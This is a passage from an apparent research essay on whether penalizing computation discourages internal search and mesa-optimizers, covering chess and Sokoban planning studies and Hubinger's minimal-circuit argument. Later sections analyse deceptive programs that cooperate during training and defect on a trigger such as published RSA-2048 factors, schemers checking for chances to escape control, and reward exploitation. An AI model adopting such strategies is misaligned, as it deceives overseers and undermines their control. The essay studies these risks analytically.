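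The broader definition matters more for mild optimization. A compute penalty favors networks that avoid comparing thousands of candidates, but a network can reach a very selective result without doing that. If it can take an arbitrary goal and work out an extreme plan from a few well-chosen subproblems, its low run time is little reassurance that its optimization is mild. Vendrov's argument gives less reason to doubt that such networks will develop, because they use much less computation than the enumeration he has in mind.

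### Small weights and short programs

Vendrov and one of his commenters disagreed about whether gradient descent selects for short descriptions at all. The commenter argued that simple behaviors correspond to more settings of a network's parameters, so training is more likely to find them. Vendrov answered that most large parameter matrices have no description shorter than the matrix itself. He thinks large networks generalize well because training finds functions with a low norm, a measure of size, rather than functions with a short description.

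The two may be closer than he assumed. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, with weights stored at a fixed precision. If K is the length of the shortest program that computes a function, the smallest weight norm of a looped network that computes the same function approaches

K / log₂ K

as K grows, when the norm is measured in suitable units. A nonzero weight holds only a few bits in its value, but its position in the network can hold many more, which is where the logarithm comes from. For a function whose shortest program has 2²⁰ bits, or about a million, the formula gives roughly 52,000 nonzero weights of the smallest allowed size. Doubling the length of the program raises this to about 100,000.

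Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. Musat's result suggests that strong enough weight decay in a looped network would favor short programs, whatever their run time. This result supports the compression argument, but only for the best possible solution, which gradient descent may never reach. Musat's preliminary work also suggests that common random distributions over weights do not favor short programs in the same way, which counts somewhat against the commenter's argument about parameter settings.

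Networks with a fixed number of layers may behave differently. Musat reports a 2025 result by Jacot that relates the smallest weight norm of one such architecture to the size of the smallest circuit that approximates the function. A circuit's size is the number of operations it performs, so smaller weights would correspond to less computation in that architecture. Weight decay might therefore act like a penalty on description length in a looped network but like a penalty on compute in a network without loops.

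Whether a length penalty favors search also depends on the language of the description. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that one can present any preference among hypotheses as a preference for short descriptions by choosing a suitable language. A search procedure that takes a few lines of ordinary code may take many weights in a network, and the penalty depends on the weights.

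### Capacity, memory and search supplied by designers

Hubinger and colleagues expect networks that can represent a wider range of algorithms to be more likely to contain a mesa-optimizer. A table that stores each output separately can never be a mesa-optimizer. But gradient descent also has to reach the mesa-optimizer through small changes that mostly improve the score, and a partly built search procedure may not improve it at all. Limited size can also favor search, because training has to get as much performance as possible from the available parameters.

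A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* suspected instead that if a network performed something like tree search, training a larger one in the same way might replace the search with heuristics. The commenter believed that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. One of the paper's authors replied that, as far as they knew, AlphaZero without its tree search was about as good as an International Master, which is strong but not superhuman.

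Another commenter described a game in which heuristics seem useless. The player starts with a random string and adds the letter A or B ten times. After each addition, the cryptographic function SHA-256 scrambles the string, and the player wins if the final string's first bit is 1. No simple rule predicts which letters will win, but about half of the 1,024 possible sequences do, so a program that can compute the function can find a winning sequence in about two tries. The first commenter replied that the claim was about realistic tasks, which they did not yet know how to define.

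Memory between steps favors search more clearly. A network that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a computation, which weakens the implicit time limit that Vendrov describes. Recurrent networks have this memory, and so do reasoning models, which can read what they have already written. One of Nohara and colleagues' models wrote 12,000 tokens without a length penalty. At Vendrov's figure of 50 serial steps per pass, that is up to 600,000 serial steps before the model answers. Vendrov's 2022 argument still applies to each token, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt that search occurs over a whole chain of thought.

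Designers can also supply the search themselves, as AlphaZero's did. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this reduces the benefit of learning a second search procedure inside the network. Their toy model shows this only if a task needs a limited number of bits, because otherwise every extra bit is equally valuable. Suppose each of 100 task types needs 125 bits and the designers supply 50. Training can provide the other 75 through tuning alone, so the network does not need to search.

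Supplied search has the advantage that its objective is easier to find and inspect. A commenter noted that with learned search, it may be very hard to tell which of a network's weights represent the objective. But supplying the search does not make the whole system milder, because each task still receives 125 bits.

### When both length and run time count

Training often puts some pressure on both length and run time. Suppose the maze example also includes a guided search program, which uses distance to the exit to choose which corridors to try. Guided search takes 2,500 bits to store and 20,000 steps to run, while plain search takes 2,000 bits and 200,000 steps. Which program has the lowest total penalty then depends on the ratio between the two penalties.

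| Penalty per bit ÷ penalty per step | Program with the lowest total penalty |
|---|---|
| Below 1.3 | List of turns |
| 1.3 to 360 | Guided search |
| Above 360 | Plain search |

A penalty on description length favors internal search, while a penalty on run time alone disfavors it. Together, they can favor a search procedure that is both compact and efficient. If description length already matters enough for training to choose plain search, adding a run-time penalty can select guided search before the penalty is large enough to select the list. The range of penalties that selects guided search widens as tasks become more diverse. With 100 mazes of the same kind, the lists take a million bits, and guided search beats them once the penalty per bit reaches about a hundredth of the penalty per step.

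Search is probably most favored when the model is small and has plenty of run time. A developer who limits the number of parameters but not the number of tokens penalizes description length much more than computation. Adding a penalty on tokens would discourage search in the written reasoning, but it would not penalize the computation within each token, so some of the search might move into the network, where it is harder to see.

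## What chess and Sokoban networks learned with limited computation

Researchers can test these arguments on chess and Sokoban networks, because many of them do a fixed amount of computation per move and can be inspected for plans. Both games reward thinking ahead, so studying these networks can show that a network can learn to plan with limited computation, though not how often networks trained on other tasks do so.

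### Strong chess without looking past the next move

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches through future moves. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, with 50 milliseconds per estimate. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years to compute. The largest transformer, which has 270 million parameters, plays by predicting the chance of winning after each legal move and picking the move with the highest chance.

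Under Vendrov's definition, scoring each move is still a small search over about 30 candidates, although almost all of the computation goes into evaluating them. A smaller model that output a move directly solved 65.7% of chess puzzles, while one that scored each move solved 83.3%. Ruoss and colleagues think the scoring model did better mainly because it had far more training examples.

The largest transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between engines, with and without search.

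| | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
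| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero. Adding search raised its rating by at least 440 points. The transformer is rated 636 points below the strongest version of Stockfish, so under the usual rating formula its expected score is about 2.5 points in 100 games. Ruoss and colleagues caution that the engines differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they receive, so the ratings are only a rough guide to what search adds.

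Networks without search have improved since then. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a newer Leela network that plays at grandmaster level using only its policy network. The full engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, but their scale isn't comparable with the one in the table.

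The transformer uses a lot of computation even though it plays without search. It reads 79 tokens for each of about 30 legal moves, so it performs roughly 640 billion multiply-adds to choose one move. Ruoss and colleagues call their models impractically slow and expect them to do badly in tournaments that limit computation. A penalty on run-time computation might therefore favor Stockfish's search over the network that imitates it. The hypothesis that time penalties disfavor search assumes that the alternative takes less computation, which isn't true here.

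### Search results stored in a network

The transformer's skill comes from search that Stockfish did earlier. This is precomputation, like the chess endgame tables, except that the network has to generalize. Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, so it could not have memorized most of the answers. The version of Leela that researchers have studied most closely also learned from search, by predicting the results of an earlier model's tree searches.

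But imitation limits what precomputation can achieve. Ruoss and colleagues think their method is unlikely to do much better than the engine that supplied the estimates. The transformer is still 412 points below that engine, so in this case moving optimization from play to training lost some of it.

Because it doesn't search, the transformer also has trouble finishing games. When several moves seem certain to win, it may switch winning plans each turn and make no progress, and sometimes it draws or loses. Ruoss and colleagues had to use Stockfish to choose among moves in these positions.

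They also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. The jump at 8 layers would fit either a transformer that looks ahead internally or one that uses heuristics that build on each other, since both would need several layers in sequence. The study did not examine what the layers compute.

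### Look-ahead inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the layers of a similar network, Leela's policy network without its tree search. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it represents each square of the board separately, so researchers can study what information it holds about a particular square.

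The study used 22,500 of 900,000 Lichess puzzles, chosen because Leela solved them and a weaker network did not. In each puzzle, the player makes the best first move, the opponent replies, and the player makes the best third move. If Leela looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first.

To test this, they changed a small detail of each position so that Leela's preferred move changed but the weaker network's output hardly did. They then ran Leela on the original position while replacing its internal values for one square with those from the altered position. Doing this for the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most important other square had an average effect of 0.55,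 enough to reduce 50% only to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Blocking this one connection, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other components follow how a particular piece moves. Stopping those for the relevant piece from passing on information about the third move's consequences reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested.

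A probe, a simple model trained to read a fact from a network's internal values, predicted the square where the third move lands with 92% accuracy when applied to the chess network Leela. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe was not computing the answer by itself.

Together, the three tests are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions. But they used puzzles where look-ahead was likely. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the first move is a sacrifice, and the results were weaker in the other 17%. Jenner and colleagues also did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play, which is what they would call search.

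*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found some evidence that the network considers several lines of play. It also found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on other puzzles and argues that learned priors, the network's general expectations about which moves are good, can override its look-ahead.

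### Planning in Sokoban without a searching teacher

Leela might look ahead only because it learned from programs that search. Sokoban networks are a better test of whether a network can develop planning without learning from such programs.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on Sokoban levels with four boxes. They gave it rewards for its moves but no game rules, search procedure or examples of good play. Their best version has three layers and runs them three times (three "ticks") before each move, which gives it nine layers of computation in sequence. The network keeps its internal state between moves, so it can continue earlier computation.

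After a billion training steps, this network solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for a large network without memory between moves. Guez and colleagues also found that their network solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. They took this as a sign of planning, though they judged planning only by behavior.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plans themselves in a network of the same design. They trained two probes on the network's activations. For each square of the board, one predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that received only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

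The plans also changed as the network kept computing. In some levels, it first planned a short route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one when the short route was impossible. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, which added 15 ticks of computation, the plans became better predictions of its later actions.

To show that the network's plans affected its behavior, researchers built 200 variants of levels where the agent could walk a short way or a long way to the boxes, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. They then edited the network's internal values to represent the long route. The agent took the long walk in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited, compared with about 30% for random edits of similar size. It pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

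Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder version of this test on difficult standard levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's action to match in 49% of cases, while changing the agent's own planned direction did so in only 7%. The network therefore seems to plan mainly where the boxes will go. Their probe could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

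The mechanism is partly known. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that some groups of the network's internal values store the direction in which the agent will push a box from each square. The network's weights encode how each push changes a box's position. At each tick, the weights extend the stored paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, while negative values mark the obstacles. Bush and colleagues had already noticed that the paths grow from both ends and compared this to bidirectional search, which is often efficient because two short searches can meet in the middle.

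It is less clear whether the network compares plans. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for several plans held at once, or a value attached to each, and found neither. They also found that the extra thinking time a level needed did not track how much work A-star needed to solve it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the sense of generating several plans and choosing the best. A network that keeps repairing one plan would fit both groups' results.

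*Pacing Outside the Box: RNNs Learn to Plan in Sokoban*, a forum post about the same research, calls the network a mesa-optimizer. A mesa-optimizer has to search among possible plans, and the evidence does not establish that this network does.

### Idle moves as extra computation

The Sokoban network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. They counted 13,702 of these cycles on levels of medium difficulty, and most of them started within the first five steps. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1, but it also gives the network three more ticks before it has to commit to a push.

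Several results suggest that pacing survives training because it gives the agent time to improve its plan. On hard levels, the plan's accuracy score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at similar times when the agent was not pacing. The plan then improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced individual cycles with waits of the same length, the agent made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

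The agent can pace without being aware that pacing gains it time. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle did little better than guessing, which suggests that the network does not represent whether it is in one. Training may have kept the behavior simply because it raised the reward.

The move penalty therefore also penalizes computation, since the network can think longer only by taking more steps. Training also reduces the value of later rewards by 3% per step, which further discourages delay. In a level that takes 30 moves, the bonus of 10 for finishing is worth about 4 at the start. Two idle moves add about 0.20 in penalties and reduce the bonus's value by about 0.24. Counting only the bonus, they are worthwhile if they raise the chance of finishing by about 11 percentage points. That is a large improvement to expect from two moves, which may explain why the agent doesn't pace before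 every push.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions of the agent that could stand still, at a penalty of 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1 per step. The penalty for moving stayed at 0.1. The agents stood still more when the penalty for it was lower, but the total number of steps they spent pacing or standing still hardly changed. All the versions solved between 60% and 70% of the medium levels.

In terms of the ticket model, demand for thinking time seems to have an elasticity well below one. But the total penalty for pausing varied only within a narrow range. Delay carries its own penalty, so halving the penalty for standing still reduces the total for a two-step pause by only about a quarter. The researchers also report no probes of these versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty affected how the networks planned.

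Bush and colleagues penalized their agent only 0.01 per move, and it also learned to plan. Comparing it with Taufeeque and colleagues' agent reveals little about the effect of the penalty's size, because that agent trained for eight times as long and with different settings.

### Heuristics, search or a mixture

These studies suggest that a limited compute budget produces a mixture of search and learned heuristics. Leela looks ahead to varying depths in complicated positions, but its general expectations can override the result. The Sokoban network builds explicit plans, but it uses learned rules to choose which paths to extend and may never compare complete alternatives. Both networks are closer to the guided search that Vendrov's critics described than to his own picture of search.

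The Sokoban results are better evidence than the chess results that a tight budget doesn't prevent planning, because the training data didn't come from search. Networks with different compute budgets also planned. Taufeeque and colleagues tested a smaller network with a single layer that runs once per move. It still had a plan and paced, but its plans predicted distant moves less accurately, and extra time did not help it solve levels with longer solutions. The network without memory also formed a plan, within a single pass through its layers. It solved 59% of medium levels, compared with 77% for the main network, even though it had more than twice as many parameters.

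Less computation therefore led to shorter or poorer plans in these comparisons, not to a more powerful search. But the networks also differed in design and number of parameters.

The Sokoban network can also plan on levels larger than those it was trained on. After Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output stage so that it could accept larger boards, it solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training levels in both dimensions. Some of the levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes. However, on a series of long zigzag levels, it solved every size up to 15 by 15 and none above that, no matter how long it was allowed to compute.

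### An experiment that varies the price

None of these studies varied a compute penalty while looking for internal search. A direct test would train the same Sokoban network under several compute penalties and use probes to look for search in each version. This would be affordable by the standards of AI research, because the main network has only 1.3 million parameters and Taufeeque and colleagues have released their models and code.

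The network would choose how many ticks to run before each move, as Graves's networks did, and receive a penalty for each tick. The present penalty of 0.1 per move is equivalent to about 0.03 per tick, so tick penalties of 0, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 would cover a useful range. The penalty per move should stay the same throughout, and rewards should be discounted only per move, so that discounting does not add a second penalty for ticks. A maximum number of ticks would keep the network with no tick penalty from running indefinitely.

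Each network trained with a compute penalty would need a comparison network trained without one and given a fixed number of ticks, equal to the average the penalized network used. Without this control, the experiment could not separate the effect of penalizing computation from the effect of having less of it. Several training runs at each penalty strength would show how much results vary by chance.

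Researchers would then train new probes for each network and edit the plans the probes found, because a probe alone can't show that the network uses a plan. They would also look for competing plans and for values attached to them. The tests should include both levels like those in training and unfamiliar ones, such as levels with larger boards or more boxes. Three patterns seem plausible as the compute penalty increases.

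| | Ticks used | Effect of editing the plan | Familiar levels solved | Unfamiliar levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics replace planning | Fall | Nearly disappears | About the same | Fall sharply |
| Plans become shorter | Fall | Remains for the next few moves only | Fall on long levels | Fall |
| Planning becomes more efficient | Fall | Remains strong | About the same | About the same or rise |

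The first pattern would support Hubinger and colleagues' hypothesis that a run-time penalty disfavors mesa-optimizers. The third would support the worry that such a penalty selects for compact search. A penalized network that solved more unfamiliar levels than both its comparison network and the network with unpenalized computation would also be evidence that a penalty can raise total optimization. Repeating the experiment with 1,000 training levels instead of the usual 900,000 would test whether a penalty removes planning more easily when the range of tasks is narrow, as it does in the toy model.

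A further version could give the agents a flawed reward. The game normally gives 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and deducts 1 for pushing it off. If the designers left out the deduction and the bonus for finishing, an agent in open space could push a box off a target, walk around it and push it back in six moves, gaining 1 point for 0.6 in move penalties each time. Counting how often agents did this at each level of compute penalty would show whether the compute penalty made them milder or just helped them exploit the flaw with less computation.

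## Whether the smallest circuit for a task can contain an optimizer

With an ideal compute penalty, training would return the program that uses the least compute to do a task well enough. No real training method can do this, but the ideal case is a useful test because if even that program can contain a dangerous optimizer, designers can't rely on a realistic penalty to exclude one.

Alignment researchers call this idea the "speed prior", a preference for faster programs among those that fit the data. The term comes from Schmidhuber's *The Speed Prior* (2002), which concerns computable predictions. Alignment researchers now use it more loosely, for almost any preference for less computation.

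### Christiano's question

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates that turns input bits into output bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. The circuit has no loops, so each gate works once per answer. For example, four gates can tell whether at least two of the bits a, b and c are 1:

(a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b)).

The circuit's size is its number of gates, here four. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, here three. Size measures all the computation that goes into one answer. It is also a kind of description length, because a circuit needs a separate gate for every operation, even where a short program could repeat one instruction many times.

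In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked in *Open question* whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", a system with its own aims that solves the problem only because doing so serves those aims. Such a system might predict well during training because only good predictors survive, then use its predictions for other purposes once conditions change.

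Christiano was fairly convinced that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that favors short programs and ignores how long they run. He suspected that they would not be a problem for a method that selected only for computational efficiency. If a circuit does some complex reasoning to decide whether to predict well, and decides that it should, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and just predict well. The smaller circuit would solve the problem equally well and could never decide to predict badly, so the circuit with the daemon was not the smallest.

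This intuition is hard to prove. Nobody had a precise definition of a daemon, and a daemon's reasoning might be so entangled with the useful computation that no efficient procedure could separate the two. A proof would therefore have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving an efficient way to build it.

Some tasks also require an agent in the circuit by definition. Suppose the task is to predict what a person will say after n steps of thought, where n is at most 100. The obvious circuit chains 100 copies of a one-step simulation and selects the output of the nth. A smaller circuit leaves out the selector and always uses the last copy. It still predicts correctly if the simulated person keeps the answer from step n whenever the input could come from training. On other inputs, that person could use the extra steps for something else. Christiano expected that a theorem would have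 to exclude such tasks.

### Hubinger's reduction

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) argues in five steps that the smallest circuit for a task can misbehave if two assumptions hold. Hubinger, who was lead author on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, wrote it at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano.

1. Take a varied set of tasks, each of which comes with its own data, such as "classify this image according to these labeled examples". Assume that the smallest circuit with a good enough average score on the set works by searching for a policy that fits the data and then running that policy.
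2. Assume that on at least one of these tasks, the search returns a badly behaved policy.
3. Combine all the tasks into one large task. It begins by presenting one of the original tasks at random, and no action leads from one original task to another.
4. The score on the combined task is then the average of the scores on the original tasks. Exactly the same circuits are good enough as before, so the smallest of them is also the same.
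5. When the combined task presents the problematic original task, this circuit finds and runs the badly behaved policy. The combined task therefore has a smallest circuit that misbehaves.

Christiano's shortcut doesn't remove the problem, because the circuit constructs the bad policy from the data at run time, using gates that also help with the other tasks. Cutting those gates would lower the average score.

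A commenter on Hubinger's post observed that the proof uses no facts about deception, so it applies to any property a policy might have. For mild optimization, the relevant property would be pursuing a goal to an extreme. If the circuit finds an extreme policy on one task in the set, the smallest circuit for the combined task also runs an extreme policy on that task.

The commenter added that the proof does not require the circuit to search. It only requires the smallest circuit for a set of tasks to behave badly on one of them, and combining the tasks then gives the same result for a single task. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but said the search was there to make its assumptions plausible. The proof's conclusion therefore depends on whether tasks like those in the first two steps exist.

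### The fastest search does not find the fastest model

Hubinger's central point is that penalizing the size of the whole circuit doesn't also make the policy it finds fast to run. The circuit's size includes the work of finding the policy as well as running it, and a policy that can be found quickly may still need a lot of compute to run.

Suppose a circuit searches by testing every program of L bits on one example. There are 2ᴸ such programs, so if the one it needs takes t steps to run, the search takes up to about 2ᴸ × t steps.

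| | Length | Steps to run | Steps to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, slow program | 20 bits | 1,000,000 | 1 trillion |
| Longer, fast program | 40 bits | 1,000 | 1,100 trillion |

Under a penalty on total computation, the short program is penalized far less, even though it takes a thousand times as many steps to run. The fast program would make up for its longer search only after about 1.1 billion uses. Each additional bit of length doubles the search, so a longer program is worth finding for a single use only if it runs more than twice as fast for every extra bit.

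A penalty on the outer program can therefore lead to an inner search that favors short programs. The compression argument suggests that short programs are the most likely to be powerful optimizers. Practical methods such as gradient descent don't test every program, but Hubinger expects any fast search to favor algorithms that are easy to reach, which will probably be simple ones.

He calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". Even if the penalty ensured that the outer program was safe, nothing would ensure that the policies it finds are safe too. A solution would need an objective that leads a model to search by the same standard used to select it. One idea is to have people evaluate the model's answers and prefer those that come from a safe kind of search. The model would then have an incentive to use that kind of search, but it is unclear whether this would work.

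A coding agent penalized for using tokens may face a similar incentive. The script that takes the fewest tokens to write could well be a brute-force search, particularly if the penalty doesn't cover the compute used to run it.

### Whether the circuit could store the answers

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, objected to Hubinger's first assumption. He argued that people use machine learning because they can't write down a good policy directly, but the smallest circuit doesn't have to be one that people could write. If optimizing for speed removes unnecessary reasoning about deception, it should also replace the search with its result. If there are several tasks, the circuit could check which one it faces and run a stored policy for it.

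Hubinger argues that stored policies take up more space as the number of tasks grows, while a learning algorithm stays the same size because each task supplies its own data. If each stored policy takes a million gates and a circuit that can learn any of the policies takes a trillion, the learning circuit is smaller once there are more than a million tasks.

This answer depends on measuring a circuit's size by its number of gates. A table with a billion entries needs billions of gates, but a circuit can find any entry in about 30 stages by halving the possibilities each time. As the table grows, a penalty on size would therefore favor learning long before a penalty on depth, the number of stages, did. Penalizing running time is closer to penalizing depth, since hardware can perform many operations at once, while penalizing operations or energy is closer to penalizing size.

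Hubinger also gave the example of finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function, one whose graph curves upward like a bowl. He would be surprised if storing the answers were faster than something like gradient descent when there are enough possible functions. Shah accepted that a table of stored answers would fail here, but still expected the fastest solution to combine very good heuristics that solve the problem directly. He thought learning at run time is useful when the designer doesn't know enough to write those heuristics.

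The convex example supports the first assumption better than the second. It shows that some tasks need a real algorithm, but gradient descent on such a function moves toward the minimum and has no aims of its own. The reduction requires a search over policies where the data fit both good and bad ones. Image classification from examples is closer to that, but nobody has shown what the smallest circuit for such a set looks like.

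Chess results give the first assumption some support, since Ruoss and colleagues' transformer imitates a search-based chess engine but needs at least as much computation. However, a trained transformer is probably far from the smallest circuit for chess.

### The time cost of hidden aims

The opposing case builds on Christiano's intuition. In *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022), Paul Colognese argues that deceptive programs have to use computation to plan their deception, so a preference for fast programs may help exclude them.

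An anonymous post from the same year, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, works this out by comparing three programs. The honest program stores a close approximation of the training objective and optimizes for it. The program with a trigger does the same until it detects that training is over, then switches to a different aim. For example, it might switch when someone publishes the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number with no publicly known factorization, because no one could fake that signal during training. The scheming program stores only a very simple aim of its own. In every episode, it has to infer the training objective and conclude that it should cooperate for now.

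| | Description length | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest program | Baseline | Baseline |
| Program with a trigger | Slightly longer | Slightly longer |
| Scheming program | Shorter | Longer |

The program with a trigger is both longer and slower than the honest one. The scheming program is shorter than the honest one but slower, so which of the two training favors depends on how much weight it puts on length versus run time. According to the post, storing a fact probably takes less computation than rediscovering it, because a search has to consider wrong answers too. The post suggests giving a network very little time per action and increasing that time only until performance is good enough, so that the honest program becomes viable before the scheming one.

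The table also helps explain a disagreement about whether favoring short descriptions produces hidden aims. Hubinger thinks it tends to. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue the opposite in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI that explains observations with a model of causes and effects. Under a preference for short descriptions, adding 10 bits of instructions for a hidden agenda would make a theory 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less likely. They also expect planning for the agenda to make the theory's predictions less accurate. They are considering a hidden aim added to an honest model, as in the program with a trigger, while Hubinger is considering a simple aim that replaces the longer, intended one, as in the scheming program.

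Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) roughly estimates both effects. Carlsmith imagines a network that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence per input. If deciding to cooperate for now takes at least 10 of those steps, it uses about 0.1% of the computation. A simpler aim might require a million fewer parameters out of a trillion, or 0.0001%. He therefore guesses that the extra computation time outweighs the reduction in length, but he calls the calculation "very initial and hazy" and warns that training may not be sensitive to differences this small.

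Memory weakens the argument. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger points out that a model could store its conclusion about what to optimize for, and would then only need time to look it up. The anonymous post concedes that a speed prior may have no effect on a network that carries memories from one episode to the next. Carlsmith thinks the check for an opportunity is harder to avoid, since a model that wants to escape human control has to repeat it as circumstances change. If its overseers often set traps, the check may take a lot of computation.

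The time-cost argument also has little bearing on mild optimization, because all three programs call the same search procedure and differ only in the aim they pass to it. The anonymous post acknowledges that a speed prior would not prevent a model from learning the simplest aim that does well in training, which may be the wrong one. A penalty could therefore favor the honest program and still leave a system that optimizes hard for a flawed objective.

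The comparison also doesn't fully answer Hubinger's reduction, where the hidden aim comes from a search at run time. The reduction requires only one search inside the circuit, whereas the anonymous post expresses doubt that searches would keep creating faster searches inside themselves, partly because there seem to be no examples in nature.

### Networks of fixed size

Neural networks may not fit any of these idealized arguments. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of one circuit whose size and run time the developers have already fixed, so it does not choose among circuits of different sizes. A critic raised this objection with Hubinger in a 2024 exchange and concluded that speed priors and circuit priors (preferences for smaller circuits) do not apply to deep learning. Hubinger replied that the formal argument is easy to adapt to algorithms of a fixed size, and the critic asked him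 for an example.

The objection seems right about ordinary networks without a compute penalty. Vendrov's argument about fixed budgets implies that removing unnecessary reasoning from such a network only frees capacity for the rest of the task. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) similarly argued that training can select against slow thinking only if it lowers the reward, which would make speed a selection pressure and not a prior. On easy inputs, a fixed network may have more layers than it needs, so hidden reasoning might not hurt performance at all.

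The objection is weaker when the amount of computation can vary. Graves's ponder cost and length penalties on reasoning models penalize the extra steps or tokens used for hidden reasoning, although gradient descent may still never reach the solution that uses the least computation.

A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* argued that the most relevant preference is for procedures that are likely to appear when developers randomly initialize a network's parameters. A small, fast circuit that rarely appears at initialization may have little influence on the trained network.

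### Hubinger's later view and recent work

Hubinger was skeptical but undecided in 2022. He thought favoring speed more would probably increase safety but might make models less competitive. One of his reasons was that fast programs can generalize badly. For example, a program might learn to simulate spheres bouncing in a box from training data in which most spheres collide only with their near neighbors. Checking only neighboring pairs saves time, so a speed prior favors this shortcut, but the simulation fails once the spheres start to mix. He thought more diverse training data might solve this particular problem.

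His doubts about the safety benefits later grew. In the 2024 exchange, he said he no longer believed that a circuit prior might rule out deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to protect aims of its own. He had also become more optimistic about answering the question with experiments than with theory.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger does not list speed or circuit priors among the research directions he recommends. He is most concerned about reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a business, because he expects enough of it to produce agents with coherent long-term goals. To study this, he favors building deliberately misaligned models, called "model organisms", and testing which training methods fix them.

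Theoretical work since 2024 doesn't seem to have settled Christiano's question for trained networks. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, still includes the question of which optimizers and architectures most strongly favor helpful or deceptive behavior. It reports no known earlier work on some of its questions, including whether training passes through phases with and without internal optimization, and whether researchers could detect and control the change.

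## Ways to limit optimization that do not reward efficiency

Designers who don't trust a compute penalty can limit something else, such as changes to the algorithm, the time a task takes, or how selective the result can be. One way to compare these designs is to check whether the agent stays mild when search needs only a hundredth of the computation. In the ticket model, an agent penalized 0.02 per unit of computation starts out accepting any plan in the best 20%, and it stays mild if it still does so after search becomes more efficient.

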